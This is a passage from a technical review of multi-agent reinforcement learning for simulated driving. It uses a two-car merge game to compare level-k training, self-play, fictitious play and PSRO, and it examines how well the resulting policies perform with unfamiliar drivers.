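Researchers who fix the reward by hand and then estimate the level can therefore get the level wrong. Sarkar also warns that researchers whose model has mistaken preferences can still explain away whatever people do as error. The intersection study, for instance, used the same weights for everyone in all situations, 0.5 for pedestrians and 0.25 each for distance and progress. A low λ might mean that drivers are careless or that their real weights are different. Sarkar then estimates the weights from driving data, separately for each theory of how drivers reason.

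In 2021, Tian and colleagues inferred both levels and rewards from data. This is the right problem to solve if levels are meant to describe people, but no inference method can tell the two drivers above apart using only that one merge. It needs data on the same person in situations where the two explanations predict different behavior. For example, if the other car visibly slows to make room, the first driver should become much more willing to go, while the second learns less from it.

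### Learning the responses from people

A simulated driver can also learn directly from the recordings. *CHARMS* and *ReWAM* both do this while still using levels. *CHARMS* first trains drivers through level-k reasoning and then adjusts them by supervised fine-tuning, in which a network learns to reproduce recorded actions. After this adjustment, a level-2 driver may no longer be a best response to level-1 drivers. *ReWAM* keeps the levels in the finished system but learns its responses from expert demonstrations, so it depends less on a correct hand-written level-0 rule.

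Both designs make sense if the levels are roughly right but the details are wrong. They also make the levels harder to test, because a network trained on human driving should resemble human driving with or without a hierarchy. A test of the levels would need to compare each network with the same network trained on the same recordings without the levels.

A simulated driver trained by imitation makes small errors that lead to situations the human drivers never got into, so the recordings have no examples of how to recover. Self-play gives cars plenty of practice at recovering, but doesn't train them to drive like people.

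### How copies settle on a rule that people don't share

In the merge game, copies of the same policy do equally well whether the rule is for the car ahead or the car behind to go first. Which rule they learn in self-play can depend on chance early in training.

The cars behind may happen to go slightly more often in the first few rounds. Once they go more than one time in six, the car ahead does better by yielding. As the cars ahead yield more, the cars behind have more reason to go, so the pattern reinforces itself. The result is a Nash equilibrium, and the training scores show no sign of a problem.

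The trained car does badly when it meets a person who follows the other rule. If the trained car is ahead, both wait, for a payoff of −1. If it is behind, both go and crash, for −10. With each position equally likely, the average payoff falls from 0.5 among copies to −5.5 with a person. More self-play would not help, because the policy already plays its own equilibrium perfectly. In the stop-line test by Sisask and colleagues, the main-road car usually gave way to the car that was supposed to stop, which shows that self-play can produce such rules.

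Fixed-level training avoids this problem because the other drivers' policies don't change during training, so a group of learners can't develop a convention that only they share. But its drivers can still learn the wrong conventions from the level-0 rule.

### A pinch of human data

Several researchers have tried to keep the practice that self-play provides while steering it towards human habits. The general method is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy departs from what people do. If h(a | s) is the probability that a human driver chooses action a in state s, a standard penalty is

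β · Σ π(a | s) · log[π(a | s) / h(a | s)],

where the sum runs over the possible actions. It is zero when the policy π matches the human probabilities and grows as π favours actions that people rarely take. With a small β, the policy can still improve on human driving where the reward is clear, and with a very large one it becomes plain imitation.

*SPACeR* uses a reference model of human driving to anchor self-play. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* adds a small amount of recorded human driving to self-play.

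The merge game suggests why a weak penalty could be enough. Suppose people let the car ahead go first 90 percent of the time, and β is 0.1. A policy that always follows the human rule loses about 0.01 of its 0.5 payoff to the penalty, leaving 0.49. A policy that always follows the opposite rule loses 0.23, leaving 0.27. The penalty barely reduces the payoff for following the human rule, but it breaks the tie between two rules that were equally good among copies of the same policy.

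It takes few recordings to find out which rule people use. In 99.8 percent of samples of ten such merges, most drivers would follow the human rule. Self-play can teach the rest, including how to steer, brake and avoid collisions. But real roads have many conventions, and a small sample may include none of the situations where some of them apply. The sample should also come from the place where the car will drive, since drivers in Tartu and Los Angeles may have different habits.

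When the human data are introduced probably matters. If the copies have already learned to let the car behind go first, a car ahead that tries the human rule crashes, and a penalty with β = 0.1 is much too weak to offset the crash. Near the start of training, before either habit has formed, the same penalty can determine which one the copies learn.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers have rarely compared assumed reasoning levels with human data under fair conditions. The merging experiment described at the beginning, in which two people in a simulator had to work out who would go first, is a suitable setting for such a comparison. Researchers could record many of these merges and set some of the participants aside for testing. They would then build four kinds of simulated driver with the same network and, for those that use a reward, the same reward: level-k drivers, imitators,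 self-play drivers, and self-play drivers with a human anchor.

Each model would assign probabilities to the unseen participants' next actions, and would score higher the more probability it gave to the action they took. This avoids counting a lack of evidence as success. The comparison should include a driver who follows the traffic rules, since that simple model did well at the intersection. Repeating the comparison with ten minutes, an hour and ten hours of recordings would show how much data the assumption of levels can replace. If the imitators score higher than the level-k drivers with only ten minutes of recordings, the assumption replaces very little data.

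The researchers could show that people reason in steps by changing what they believe about other drivers, which would be stronger evidence than good predictions alone. Before a merge, they could tell some participants that the other driver always gives way and others that the driver never does, then show both groups the same approaching car. If people act on their beliefs about others, the two groups should behave differently. A model that imitates drivers using only positions and speeds would predict no difference.

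The researchers could then tell participants what the other driver expects them to do. Someone who hears "she thinks you'll give way" should conclude that she will go, and therefore yield, while someone who hears "she thinks you'll go" should go. A person who reasons only at level 1 has no use for this information, because they assume the other driver is level 0, and a level-0 driver's actions don't depend on what she expects. The share of people who respond to it would be a direct estimate of how many reason at level 2 or above at a merge.

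The last stage would be to train a separate ego vehicle among each kind of simulated driver, then have each vehicle merge with the participants who were set aside. Level-k traffic might train a vehicle well even if its simulated drivers predict people poorly. If the vehicle trained in it crashed and deadlocked less often than those trained with human data, engineers would have a reason to keep the levels, whether or not human drivers reason that way.

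## Does training settle down?

A training run converges if the policy stops changing with further practice, and a sequence of runs converges if each run produces the same policy as the one before. In fixed-level training, single runs usually converge, but the sequence of levels may not, and then the finished driver depends on the level at which the researchers stop. When all the cars learn at the same time, even a single run can cycle through policies without converging.

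### Why the levels can alternate for ever

While the other drivers' policies are held fixed, the ego vehicle has an ordinary single-agent problem, and some algorithms provably find a best response when such a problem is small. Neural networks weaken that guarantee, but the average reward levelled off in all of Albaba and Yildiz's runs.

Stable training at one level is no evidence that the next level's policy will be similar. Bouton and colleagues point out that repeated best responses may never converge as the level rises, but if they do, the result is a Nash equilibrium. This is because if level k+1 drives exactly like level k, then level k's policy is a best response to copies of itself.

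Strict levels never settle down in the two-car merge game. Suppose the other driver goes with probability q. Going then earns −10q + (1 − q) = 1 − 11q on average, and yielding earns −(1 − q) = q − 1, so going is better only when q is below 1/6. Each strict level either always goes or always yields, so the next level always does the opposite, and the levels alternate forever. The only policy that is a best response to itself is to go one time in six.

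Even if a level learned that policy, the next one might not keep it. Every policy earns the same −5/6 against a driver who goes one time in six, so the next level could learn to go every time, and the alternation would start again.

An equilibrium also doesn't guarantee smooth traffic. In the earlier self-play example, each car goes with probability 1/6, so both go and crash in 1/36 of meetings, both wait in 25/36, and exactly one goes in only 10/36.

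### How an error passes up the levels

Each level trains against the one below, including its mistakes, so a single error can change every later level. Suppose the level-1 driver in the merge game has not trained enough and still goes 20 percent of the time. Because that is more than one sixth, level 2 learns to yield, when it would have learned to go against a fully trained level 1. Level 3 then goes instead of yielding, and every later level is reversed too.

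If level 1 had gone only 15 percent of the time, the later levels would have been unaffected. Level 1's average reward against level 0 would be −1.5 in that case and −2 in the other, so it is hard to tell from the training curve which error affects the later levels.

Deliberate randomness has a different effect. In Albaba and Yildiz's method, a higher temperature T makes drivers' choices more random. If every driver in the merge game uses T = 1, the levels still alternate. With T = 3, the swings shrink from level to level, and the drivers settle on going about 34 percent of the time. They also crash in about 11 percent of their meetings, four times the rate at the Nash equilibrium. The levels can therefore converge because the drivers are erratic, even though each driver would do better to yield.

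### Taking turns to learn

The alternation in the merge game occurs because both cars switch to the new policy together. It disappears if they have separate policies and take turns learning. If both cars go at first, car A learns to yield. Going is still car B's best response, and neither car has a reason to change again.

This works because the merge is a potential game, which means that whenever one driver switches actions, that driver's gain or loss equals the change in a single score. The score is 2 if exactly one car goes, 0 for a deadlock and −8 for a crash. If drivers switch one at a time, and only when they gain by it, each switch raises the score, so they must eventually stop switching.

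Bouton and colleagues' curriculum separates the roles this way, with odd levels merging and even levels keeping their lane. With strict levels and the merge game's payoffs, levels 1, 3 and 5 would all yield, and levels 2 and 4 would all go. Each role would therefore have a settled policy, even though the same sequence alternates endlessly when the roles share one policy.

Not all games are this convenient. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) generated payoff tables at random and looked for cycles, which are loops of best responses that lead back to where they started. With ten actions per player and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, only 2.7 percent of games had no cycle. Six learning rules that are more realistic than simple best response, including fictitious play and a form of level-k learning, also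 failed to converge more often in games where cycles took up more of the best responses.

Drivers' interests overlap much more than those players' do. Across the four outcomes of the merge game, the correlation between the two drivers' payoffs is about +0.99, mainly because a crash is terrible for both. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) show in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* that in the extreme case where both players always receive the same payoff, players who take turns always end at an equilibrium in which neither randomises. That is encouraging for driving, although real traffic has many more than two players.

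With more players, the order in which they learn can matter a great deal. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, found that players who update in a fixed rotation reach such an equilibrium in a vanishingly small share of large games, while players who update in random order reach one in almost all large games that have one. A program that trains many separate driving policies may therefore do better to choose the next learner at random.

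### Mixing the levels as fictitious play

A learner can also respond to all the earlier policies instead of only the newest. In the merge game, an even mixture of the lower levels kept levels 1 to 5 yielding. The table shows why, and how the sequence continues:

| Level | Share of lower levels that go | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yield |
| 2 | 1/2 | Yield |
| 3 | 1/3 | Yield |
| 4 | 1/4 | Yield |
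| 5 | 1/5 | Yield |
| 6 | 1/6 | Either |
| 7 | 1/7, if level 6 yields | Go |
| 8 | 2/8 | Yield |

If ties always lead to yielding, the next levels to go are 13, 19, 25 and every sixth level after that. Of the first 100 levels, 17 go, and the share approaches one sixth as more levels are added.

This is fictitious play, with each level as one round. Let p be the share of the first k levels that go, and let x be 1 if the next level goes and 0 if it yields. The new share is

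p + (x − p) / (k + 1),

which is the belief update given by Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang (2026), in *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers*, with level 0 as the initial belief. Each new level moves the average less than the one before, so the average can settle although the newest policy keeps switching.

The difference between the average policy and the newest one matters when choosing a policy for a car. To drive at the equilibrium, each car must pick one of the levels at random before a merge, independently of the other car. If both cars always use the newest level, they always do the same thing. Over many levels, they crash in a sixth of their meetings and deadlock in the rest, for an average of −2.5, three times as bad as the equilibrium's −0.83.

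Regret, a standard measure of distance from equilibrium, is how much a player could gain by switching to a best response while everyone else stays the same. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, call the sum of all players' regrets NashConv. NashConv is 4 for two level-1 drivers and 20 for two level-2 drivers, but only about 0.01 for two drivers who each pick a level at random from the first 100.

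### When fictitious play converges

Mathematicians have proved that the averages in fictitious play approach equilibrium in several kinds of game. Liang and colleagues list two-player zero-sum games (where one player's gain is the other's loss), games with two actions per player, most games where one player has two actions and the other has more, and potential games. *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria* (2026) adds symmetric games with a mixed strategy to which a population returns after a small disturbance. The merge game belongs to several of these classes, so it is not surprising that its averages settle.

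Fictitious play can fail to converge even when each player has only three actions. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley constructed a game in which both players keep cycling through the same combinations of actions, repeating each one for longer than the last. These stretches grow exponentially, fast enough that the averages of past play never settle. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, reproduced the cycle on a computer and proposed starting from random strategies. This remedy addresses Shapley's example but doesn't prove that fictitious play converges in general.

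Driving involves more than two actions and is not purely competitive. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, observe that many real problems mix the competition of zero-sum games with the common interests of potential games, and they extend the guarantees to some of these mixtures. Researchers can also try to choose rewards that make driving a potential game, the kind of model Yan and Liu use for their forced merge.

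A guarantee of convergence may be of little practical use if convergence is slow. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) prove in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that fictitious play can converge very slowly even in zero-sum games. In one of their games, with 20 actions per player, the distance from equilibrium after t rounds shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/4), so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Every round of mixed-level training is a full training run. Each run took Bouton and colleagues an hour, and they stopped after five.

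### When everyone learns at once

In self-play, the drivers train at the same time rather than one after another. The rules of the road stay the same, but each update to the other drivers slightly changes the problem the ego vehicle has to solve. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (2026) describes this as a fixed game that produces a series of changing single-agent problems.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that the ego vehicle's reward can change even when its policy doesn't. Suppose the ego vehicle always yields in the merge game. It earns 0 while the other driver always goes, but −1 once the other driver learns to yield. A learning program that keeps old experiences, as a deep Q-network does, will mix those from before and after the change, so what it learns may not fit either version of the driver.

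The car's best response changes when the other driver's behavior does. Once the other driver yields, the car should start going, which in turn changes what the other driver should do. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that researchers also call this non-stationarity the "moving target problem". Smaller learning steps make the best response change more slowly, but don't guarantee that either driver will reach it.

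In the merge game, training does settle down when the cars learn in small steps. If car A goes with probability p and car B with probability q, the slope of A's average reward with respect to p is 2 − 12q, and the slope of B's with respect to q is 2 − 12p. If the cars learn separately, starting from p = 0.20 and q = 0.15, A's slope is +0.2 and B's is −0.4, so A goes more often and B less often. The gap widens until A always goes and B always yields.

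If B had started as the bolder driver, the roles would have been reversed. Two cars that share one policy can't take different roles like this, so they approach the equilibrium at one sixth instead. Simultaneous learning settles in both cases, but the result depends on whether the cars share a policy and on how they start.

### Training all the levels in parallel

Levels can give simultaneous learning a definite direction. Cui, Hu and colleagues trained five levels at the same time in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022). Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and players give each other hints. A perfect score is 25, and a team that plays too many wrong cards loses all its points.

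Level 0 acts at random and never changes. Each higher level learns to play with the level directly below and regularly fetches that level's latest version. Level 1 therefore learns against a fixed policy, and once level 1 settles, level 2 does the same. No level responds to a level above it, so the learners can't keep changing in response to one another.

For comparison, Cui and colleagues trained the levels in the usual way, one after another, for 24 hours each. Training them in parallel took 24 hours in total. They repeated both procedures five times and paired level-5 players with level-4 players from the same run and from other runs.

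| How the levels trained | Score with level 4 from the same run | Score with level 4 from another run | Games with another run's level 4 that lost all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 22.77 | 17.04 | 19.8% |
| In parallel | 23.47 | 23.16 | 0.6% |

With partners from their own run, both kinds of player lost all their points in only 0.4 percent of games. The runs that trained one level after another had each converged, but to different habits. The 19.8 percent figure varied widely between pairings, so some runs were apparently far less compatible than others.

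Cui and colleagues explain that a player who trains with one frozen partner learns that partner's quirks, and the player at the next level then learns to rely on them too. In parallel training, the partner starts out almost random and keeps changing, so the learner sees more situations and can't depend on any one habit. The networks' reward estimates support this account. In more than 90 percent of the lost games they checked, the player had expected a positive reward from the move that ended the game. Errors this large suggest that the player was in a situation its training hadn't covered.

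Non-stationarity helped in Hanabi, which complicates the case for freezing the traffic. But Hanabi players share a single goal, and a random partner is a sensible starting point for them because its hints carry no hidden meaning. A random driver is a much stranger starting point for traffic. Parallel training also wouldn't stop the levels from alternating in the merge game. Level 2 might yield early on, while level 1 still goes fairly often, but it would switch to going once level 1 learned to yield.

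Cui and colleagues' best player was an extra one that learned alongside the hierarchy and responded to all its levels, mostly the top two. Paired with its equivalent from another run, it scored 23.29, while level 5 alone scored 22.14.

### Levels inside a single update

Levels can also help learners anticipate each other. In ordinary simultaneous learning, each agent adjusts its policy to the others' policies from before the update, although those are about to change too. *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by calculating each update several times.

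Let θᵢ be the parameters of agent i's policy, θ₋ᵢ those of everyone else, Jᵢ the agent's expected reward and η the learning rate. The update at level k is

θᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = θᵢ + η ∇Jᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾),

where ∇Jᵢ is the direction in which agent i's own parameters should move to raise its reward fastest. At level 1, the agents respond to each other's current policies, as usual. At level 2, they go back to the same starting parameters and respond to the policies that the level-1 update would have produced. Only the last calculation counts, so however many levels there are, each policy moves by a single step.

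The two separate learners in the merge game show the effect. They start at p = 0.20 and q = 0.15, with a learning rate of 0.05.

| Calculation | Car A goes with probability | Car B goes with probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Level 1 (ordinary update) | 0.210 | 0.130 | 0.080 |
| Level 2 | 0.222 | 0.124 | 0.098 |
| Level 3 | 0.226 | 0.117 | 0.109 |
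| Limit | 0.234 | 0.109 | 0.125 |

Because each car anticipates the other's change, the two agree sooner on who will go.

Reddi and colleagues prove that these calculations converge if η is less than 1/(L(n − 1)), where n is the number of agents and L measures how strongly a change in the others' policies affects an agent's slope. In the merge game, L is 12 and n is 2, so the condition is that η is below 1/12. When η is 0.05, each correction is 0.6 times the size of the one before, but at 0.1 it would be 1.2 times the size, and the levels would swing further and further apart. With 126 separate learners and the same L, the upper bound on η would be 125 times lower.

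They also prove that, under further conditions on the learning rate, agents that start close enough to a local Nash equilibrium will converge to it. At such a point, no agent can raise its reward by slightly changing its own parameters, though a much larger change might still raise it. The proof doesn't cover agents that start far away.

The experiments added a second level to existing algorithms. One, a multi-agent version of PPO, was changed to multiply the usual ratio of new to old action probabilities by the same ratio for the other agents, so the extra level needs no extra simulation. This version did at least as well as every competing method on 9 of 11 maps in a simplified StarCraft simulator. Another algorithm with the added level matched or beat its competitors on all eight maps in StarCraft II, and was the only one to win more than 5 percent of battles on two of the hardest maps.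 It also performed best at the end of training in four tasks where several agents control different parts of one robot's body.

Most of the benefit came from level 2, while computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of levels. In all these tests, the learners were on the same side, and Reddi and colleagues leave competition between them to future work. Drivers at a merge are partly cooperating and partly competing, since both want to avoid a crash but each would rather go first.

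### Policy-space response oracles

Fixed-level training, mixed-level training and simultaneous learning differ in which policies the learner responds to. Lanctot and colleagues made this choice a setting in a general method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). They also devised joint-policy correlation, a measure of overfitting to training partners.

1. Give each player a first policy, usually a random one.
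2. Simulate every combination of the players' policies and record the average rewards in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to assign a probability to each policy. These probabilities are the "meta-strategy".
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the meta-strategy.
5. Add the new policies to the collection, fill in the missing parts of the table and return to step 3.

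Different rules for assigning the probabilities produce familiar methods:

| Where the probability goes | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| All on the newest finished policy | Iterated best response, as in strict level-k training |
| Equally on all finished policies | Fictitious play |
| On an equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle |
| All on the policy still in training | Independent learning, where everyone learns at once |

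Double oracle avoids endless cycles because it keeps old policies and stops when no new one would help. In the merge game, it starts with Go and adds Yield, the best response. The table then includes every policy in the game. If the program chooses the mixed equilibrium, which plays Go with probability one sixth, no policy can earn more against it and training ends. Training in strict levels would keep switching between the two policies, and fictitious play would take many rounds to approach the equilibrium proportions.

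Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues explain in their survey that this version of PSRO converges in any game with a finite number of policies, as long as training always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists. In the worst case, it converges only after adding every possible policy. Reinforcement learning may also miss an improvement, so a run may stop before it reaches an equilibrium.

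A learner that responds only to an equilibrium of a small table may also never practise against policies that the equilibrium leaves out. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy in the collection at least a small probability. This keeps some variety in training, but the learner then responds to a mixture slightly different from the equilibrium.

### What PSRO would cost on the road

With K policies for each of n players, the payoff table has Kⁿ entries, so ten policies and eight cars give 100 million. If the cars are interchangeable, the number of distinct combinations falls to 24,310, but each still needs enough simulated drives for a reliable average. Lanctot and colleagues also developed a version that trains a fixed number of levels in parallel without storing the table, and Cui and colleagues drew on it for their Hanabi players.

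Training the policies also takes a long time. Albaba and Yildiz needed about 20 hours for one level, so 50 rounds at that speed would take about six weeks for a single type of driver. For a merge, training separate policies for the merging car and the car behind the gap would take twice as long.

Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, reduce the number of simulated games needed by letting all the players learn from the same ones. The players mostly follow the current meta-strategy but sometimes try policies still in training. In a small version of poker, this method came close to the accuracy of ordinary PSRO with half as many training games. In three simulated contests between moving agents, both forms of PSRO ended nearer to equilibrium than either independent learning or a method that shares information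 between learners during training.

All of those tests set two sides against each other. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same average payoff, so it hardly matters which one the program finds. But at a merge, "A goes, B yields" and "B goes, A yields" both have a NashConv of zero. PSRO can settle on either, and the payoff table doesn't show which one other drivers will expect.

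## How do policies fare against drivers they never trained with?

Training can settle on either equilibrium of a merge, in which one car or the other yields, so a policy that drives perfectly with its training partners may do badly in other traffic. Another driver might find a better response to it than its training partners did. People might learn that it always gives way and push in front of it. It might also crash with well-meaning drivers who have different habits. These weaknesses need separate tests because a policy can have one without the others.

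### Exploitability when the game is not zero-sum

In a two-player zero-sum game such as poker, a policy's exploitability is how much it loses to an opponent who plays the best response. Drivers don't win what others lose, so for driving, exploitability here means NashConv, the sum of what each driver could gain by deviating alone:

NashConv = Σᵢ [ max J(π′, π₋ᵢ) − J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ].

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of every driver except i, and the maximum is over every policy π′ that driver i could switch to. The calculation for the two-car merge game follows.

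| What the two drivers do | Average payoff now | Payoff after switching alone | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | −1 each | 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Both go | −10 each | 0 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| One goes, one yields | 1 and 0 | No gain possible | 0 |
| Both go one time in six | −0.83 each | No gain possible | 0 |
| Both go half the time | −2.5 each | −0.5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

Exploitability measures how much a driver could gain by changing its policy, not how safe the policy is. Two drivers who each toss a coin to decide whether to yield have the same exploitability as two who always yield, but the coin-tossers crash in a quarter of their meetings and the others never crash.

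NashConv doesn't detect when one driver always gives way to another who always goes. Their NashConv is zero, even though one gets a payoff of 1 every time and the other gets 0. It also doesn't detect a convention shared only by copies of the same policy, such as letting the car behind go first, because the copies are in equilibrium with each other.

A driver who best-responds to another at a merge can make the other better off, whereas a poker player who best-responds to a weak opponent makes that opponent worse off. If two drivers are both yielding and one decides to go, the other's payoff rises from −1 to 0 because the deadlock is over.

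### Do people take advantage of cautious cars?

A car that always yields gives other drivers a reason to go first, but training it among drivers whose policies are fixed can't show whether people would learn to go first.

The best-controlled road test is by Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026), in *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, a report for the US road-safety agency. In 2019 they repeatedly drove a Cadillac around a fixed highway route in Maryland, sometimes unmarked and sometimes with signs calling it self-driving. Other drivers stared at the marked car and took longer to pass it, but how often they cut in front of it or tailgated it did not differ significantly. Drivers tailgated less when a sign read "Automation ON" than when it read "Automation OFF". However, few of them could have encountered an automated car before, so they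 had little chance to learn how one behaves.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used recordings from Waymo's automated cars to compare 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo car with 3,172 in front of human drivers nearby. The median gap was 7.6 metres for the Waymo cars and 9.6 metres for the human drivers, and a difference remained among cars at similar speeds. But gaps under five metres were rarer in front of the Waymo cars (9.1 percent against 14.4).

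Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car that won't contest the gap, or they may have judged correctly that its smooth braking makes a smaller gap safe. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The typical driver who cut in was also travelling about 7 kilometres per hour faster than the Waymo car, so the gap was already growing, and a driver pulling away needs less room. There is also a problem with the measurements. The median smallest distance during the lane change is 12.1 metres, which is larger than the median gap on entering the lane, and that is impossible if both follow the definitions given.

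Smaller experiments have also had conflicting results. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* reports that aggressive drivers, but not moderate or defensive ones, were more likely to take advantage of defensive automated cars than of human-driven ones. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022) found in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* that their 36 participants jaywalked more often in front of automated vehicles in virtual reality. In a pilot study by TRL, a British transport research company, most drivers judged gaps by size and safety whichever kind of car was coming, though a few felt more confident about pulling out in front of an automated one.

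Some people may plausibly take advantage of cautious cars, but none of these studies reliably shows how often this happens on real roads. A better study would vary how readily the same car gives way, keep its appearance constant, and follow drivers who meet it repeatedly over months.

### Swapping partners between training runs

Policies can also fail with partners who have no wish to exploit them. To measure this, Lanctot and colleagues train two players together several times, changing only the random seed. They then pair player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run, and average the pair's total reward over 100 games. If D is the average for players who trained together and O the average for players from different runs, the proportional loss is

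R = (D − O) / D.

This is the joint-policy correlation test. A large R means that the players have adapted to their particular partners.

In the merge game, the test can detect policies that work only with the partners they trained with. Suppose the two cars learn separate policies. In one run, car A learns to go and car B learns to yield, and in another run they learn the reverse. Each pair earns a total of 1. If car A from the first run meets car B from the second, both go and they crash, for a total of −20. The other two cars both yield and deadlock, for a total of −2.

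Lanctot and colleagues ran the test on simple games in which two players move around a grid and see only part of it. In laser tag, a player scores by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. In the others, players collect apples or find their way to a destination. The table compares players who learned independently at the same time with players from a ten-level hierarchy trained in parallel.

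| Game | Loss with a stranger, independent learners | Loss with a stranger, ten-level hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Collecting apples | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Finding a path | 2.2% | None |

Overfitting to partners was severe in laser tag, and the hierarchy removed most of it. Five levels did nearly as well as ten on the largest map, with a loss of 15.6 percent. But in games where players hardly needed to coordinate, players trained with the hierarchy earned less with strangers than independent learners did, by about 6 percent when collecting apples and 14 percent when finding a path.

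A merge depends heavily on what the other driver does, so these results favour training against several levels. But the test is easy because the unfamiliar drivers have the same network, reward and learning algorithm as the policy being tested. Passing it therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy will work with human drivers, though a policy that fails it will probably fail with them too.

### Eight kinds of traffic

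Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, test policies among drivers that differ much more. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, takes roads and starting positions from Waymo's recordings. The policy under test drives the ego vehicle, and the other cars behave in one of eight ways:

- **IDM:** they follow their lane and the car ahead by formula.
- **Self-play:** they are copies of a policy trained by self-play with PPO, using a simple reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road.
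- **SMART:** a network trained to imitate recorded drivers controls them.
- **Replay:** they repeat their recorded movements and react to nothing.
- **Aggressive, normal and cautious:** a second self-play network drives them, with adjustable reward weights as in Gigaflow.
- **Mixture:** the aggressive, normal and cautious styles share the road.

One set of 1,000 scenarios is a random sample. A second set of 1,000 contains the most interactive scenes, chosen mainly for crossing paths, near-collisions, and braking or steering close to other cars. Scenes where the ego vehicle needs no turn or lane change count half as much.

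A scenario scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise the score, out of 100, is a weighted average of alignment with the lane (50%), closeness to its centre (30%) and comfort (20%). The table compares the self-play policy, averaged over three training runs, with SMART and two rule-based planners. One planner follows the IDM, and the other, PDM, chooses among 15 IDM plans with different target speeds and can't change lanes.

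| Surrounding traffic | IDM planner, interactive | PDM, interactive | SMART, interactive | Self-play, interactive | PDM, random | Self-play, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 20.6 | 29.2 | 33.8 | 59.5 | 67.1 | 64.6 |
| IDM | 15.1 | 24.1 | 28.1 | 45.1 | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| SMART | 15.7 | 30.4 | 36.8 | 47.2 | 61.1 | 56.8 |
| Replay | 12.2 | 20.7 | 38.3 | 37.1 | 56.9 | 53.4 |
| Aggressive | 11.2 | 20.8 | 23.7 | 46.5 | 55.4 | 58.0 |
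| Normal | 8.0 | 14.0 | 18.8 | 42.6 | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| Cautious | 5.4 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 52.3 |
| Mixture | 7.8 | 12.7 | 14.9 | 42.6 | 51.6 | 55.4 |

On the interactive set, the self-play policy beats both rule-based planners in all eight kinds of traffic. It does far better among copies of itself than in any other traffic. Those copies are the least realistic simulated traffic, scoring 0.64 on a standard measure of realism, compared with 0.67 for IDM cars, 0.74 for SMART and 0.80 for the recordings.

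### Overfitting or harder traffic?

The scores alone don't establish Distelzweig and colleagues' conclusion that self-play policies overfit to the drivers they train with. On the interactive set, the self-play policy's score fell by 24 percent when the traffic changed from self-play to IDM. The IDM planner's score fell by 27 percent and PDM's by 18 percent, although neither had trained with other drivers.

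Self-play cars may be easier to drive among. The simulator removes every car that reaches its goal, and the self-play policy reached its goal in 97 percent of scenarios among its own copies. If the surrounding copies do about as well, the road clears quickly. IDM cars never change lanes to get around an obstruction, so they are more likely to stay in the way.

The comparison also depends on whether losses are measured in points or percent. The self-play policy lost 14.4 points and the IDM planner only 5.5, because the planner's score was already low. On the random set, where their scores are closer, the self-play policy lost 10 percent, compared with 6 percent for the IDM planner and 5 percent for PDM. This is some evidence of overfitting, but the effect is much smaller than the headline scores suggest.

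A second self-play policy is the network that *CounterPlay* starts from. It was trained with adjustable reward weights, and it also drives the benchmark's aggressive, normal and cautious cars. It never trained with the simple-reward self-play cars. With its weights set to normal, it scored 66.8 among those cars on the interactive set, compared with 60.6 among copies of itself with the same setting. It averaged 59.5 in the four kinds of traffic made from its own network and 57.6 in the other four. Familiar traffic gave it little advantage, possibly because it had trained with varied reward weights.

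The collision rates are stronger evidence of overfitting. The next table gives the share of interactive scenarios in which the ego vehicle caused a crash. The self-play figures appear to come from one of the three training runs.

| Ego vehicle | Among self-play cars | Among IDM cars | Among replayed cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM planner | 1.5% | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| PDM | 0.9% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| SMART | 3.5% | 14.3% | 8.7% |
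| Self-play | 0.5% | 4.0% | 21.2% |

The self-play policy caused eight times as many crashes among IDM cars as among its own copies, while the IDM planner's rate barely changed. But the rule-based planners are imperfect controls because they reached their goals in less than a third of these scenarios, so they may have avoided many of the encounters in which the self-play policy crashed. SMART, which never trained with self-play cars, also crashed four times as often among IDM cars, so some of the increase may come from the IDM traffic itself.

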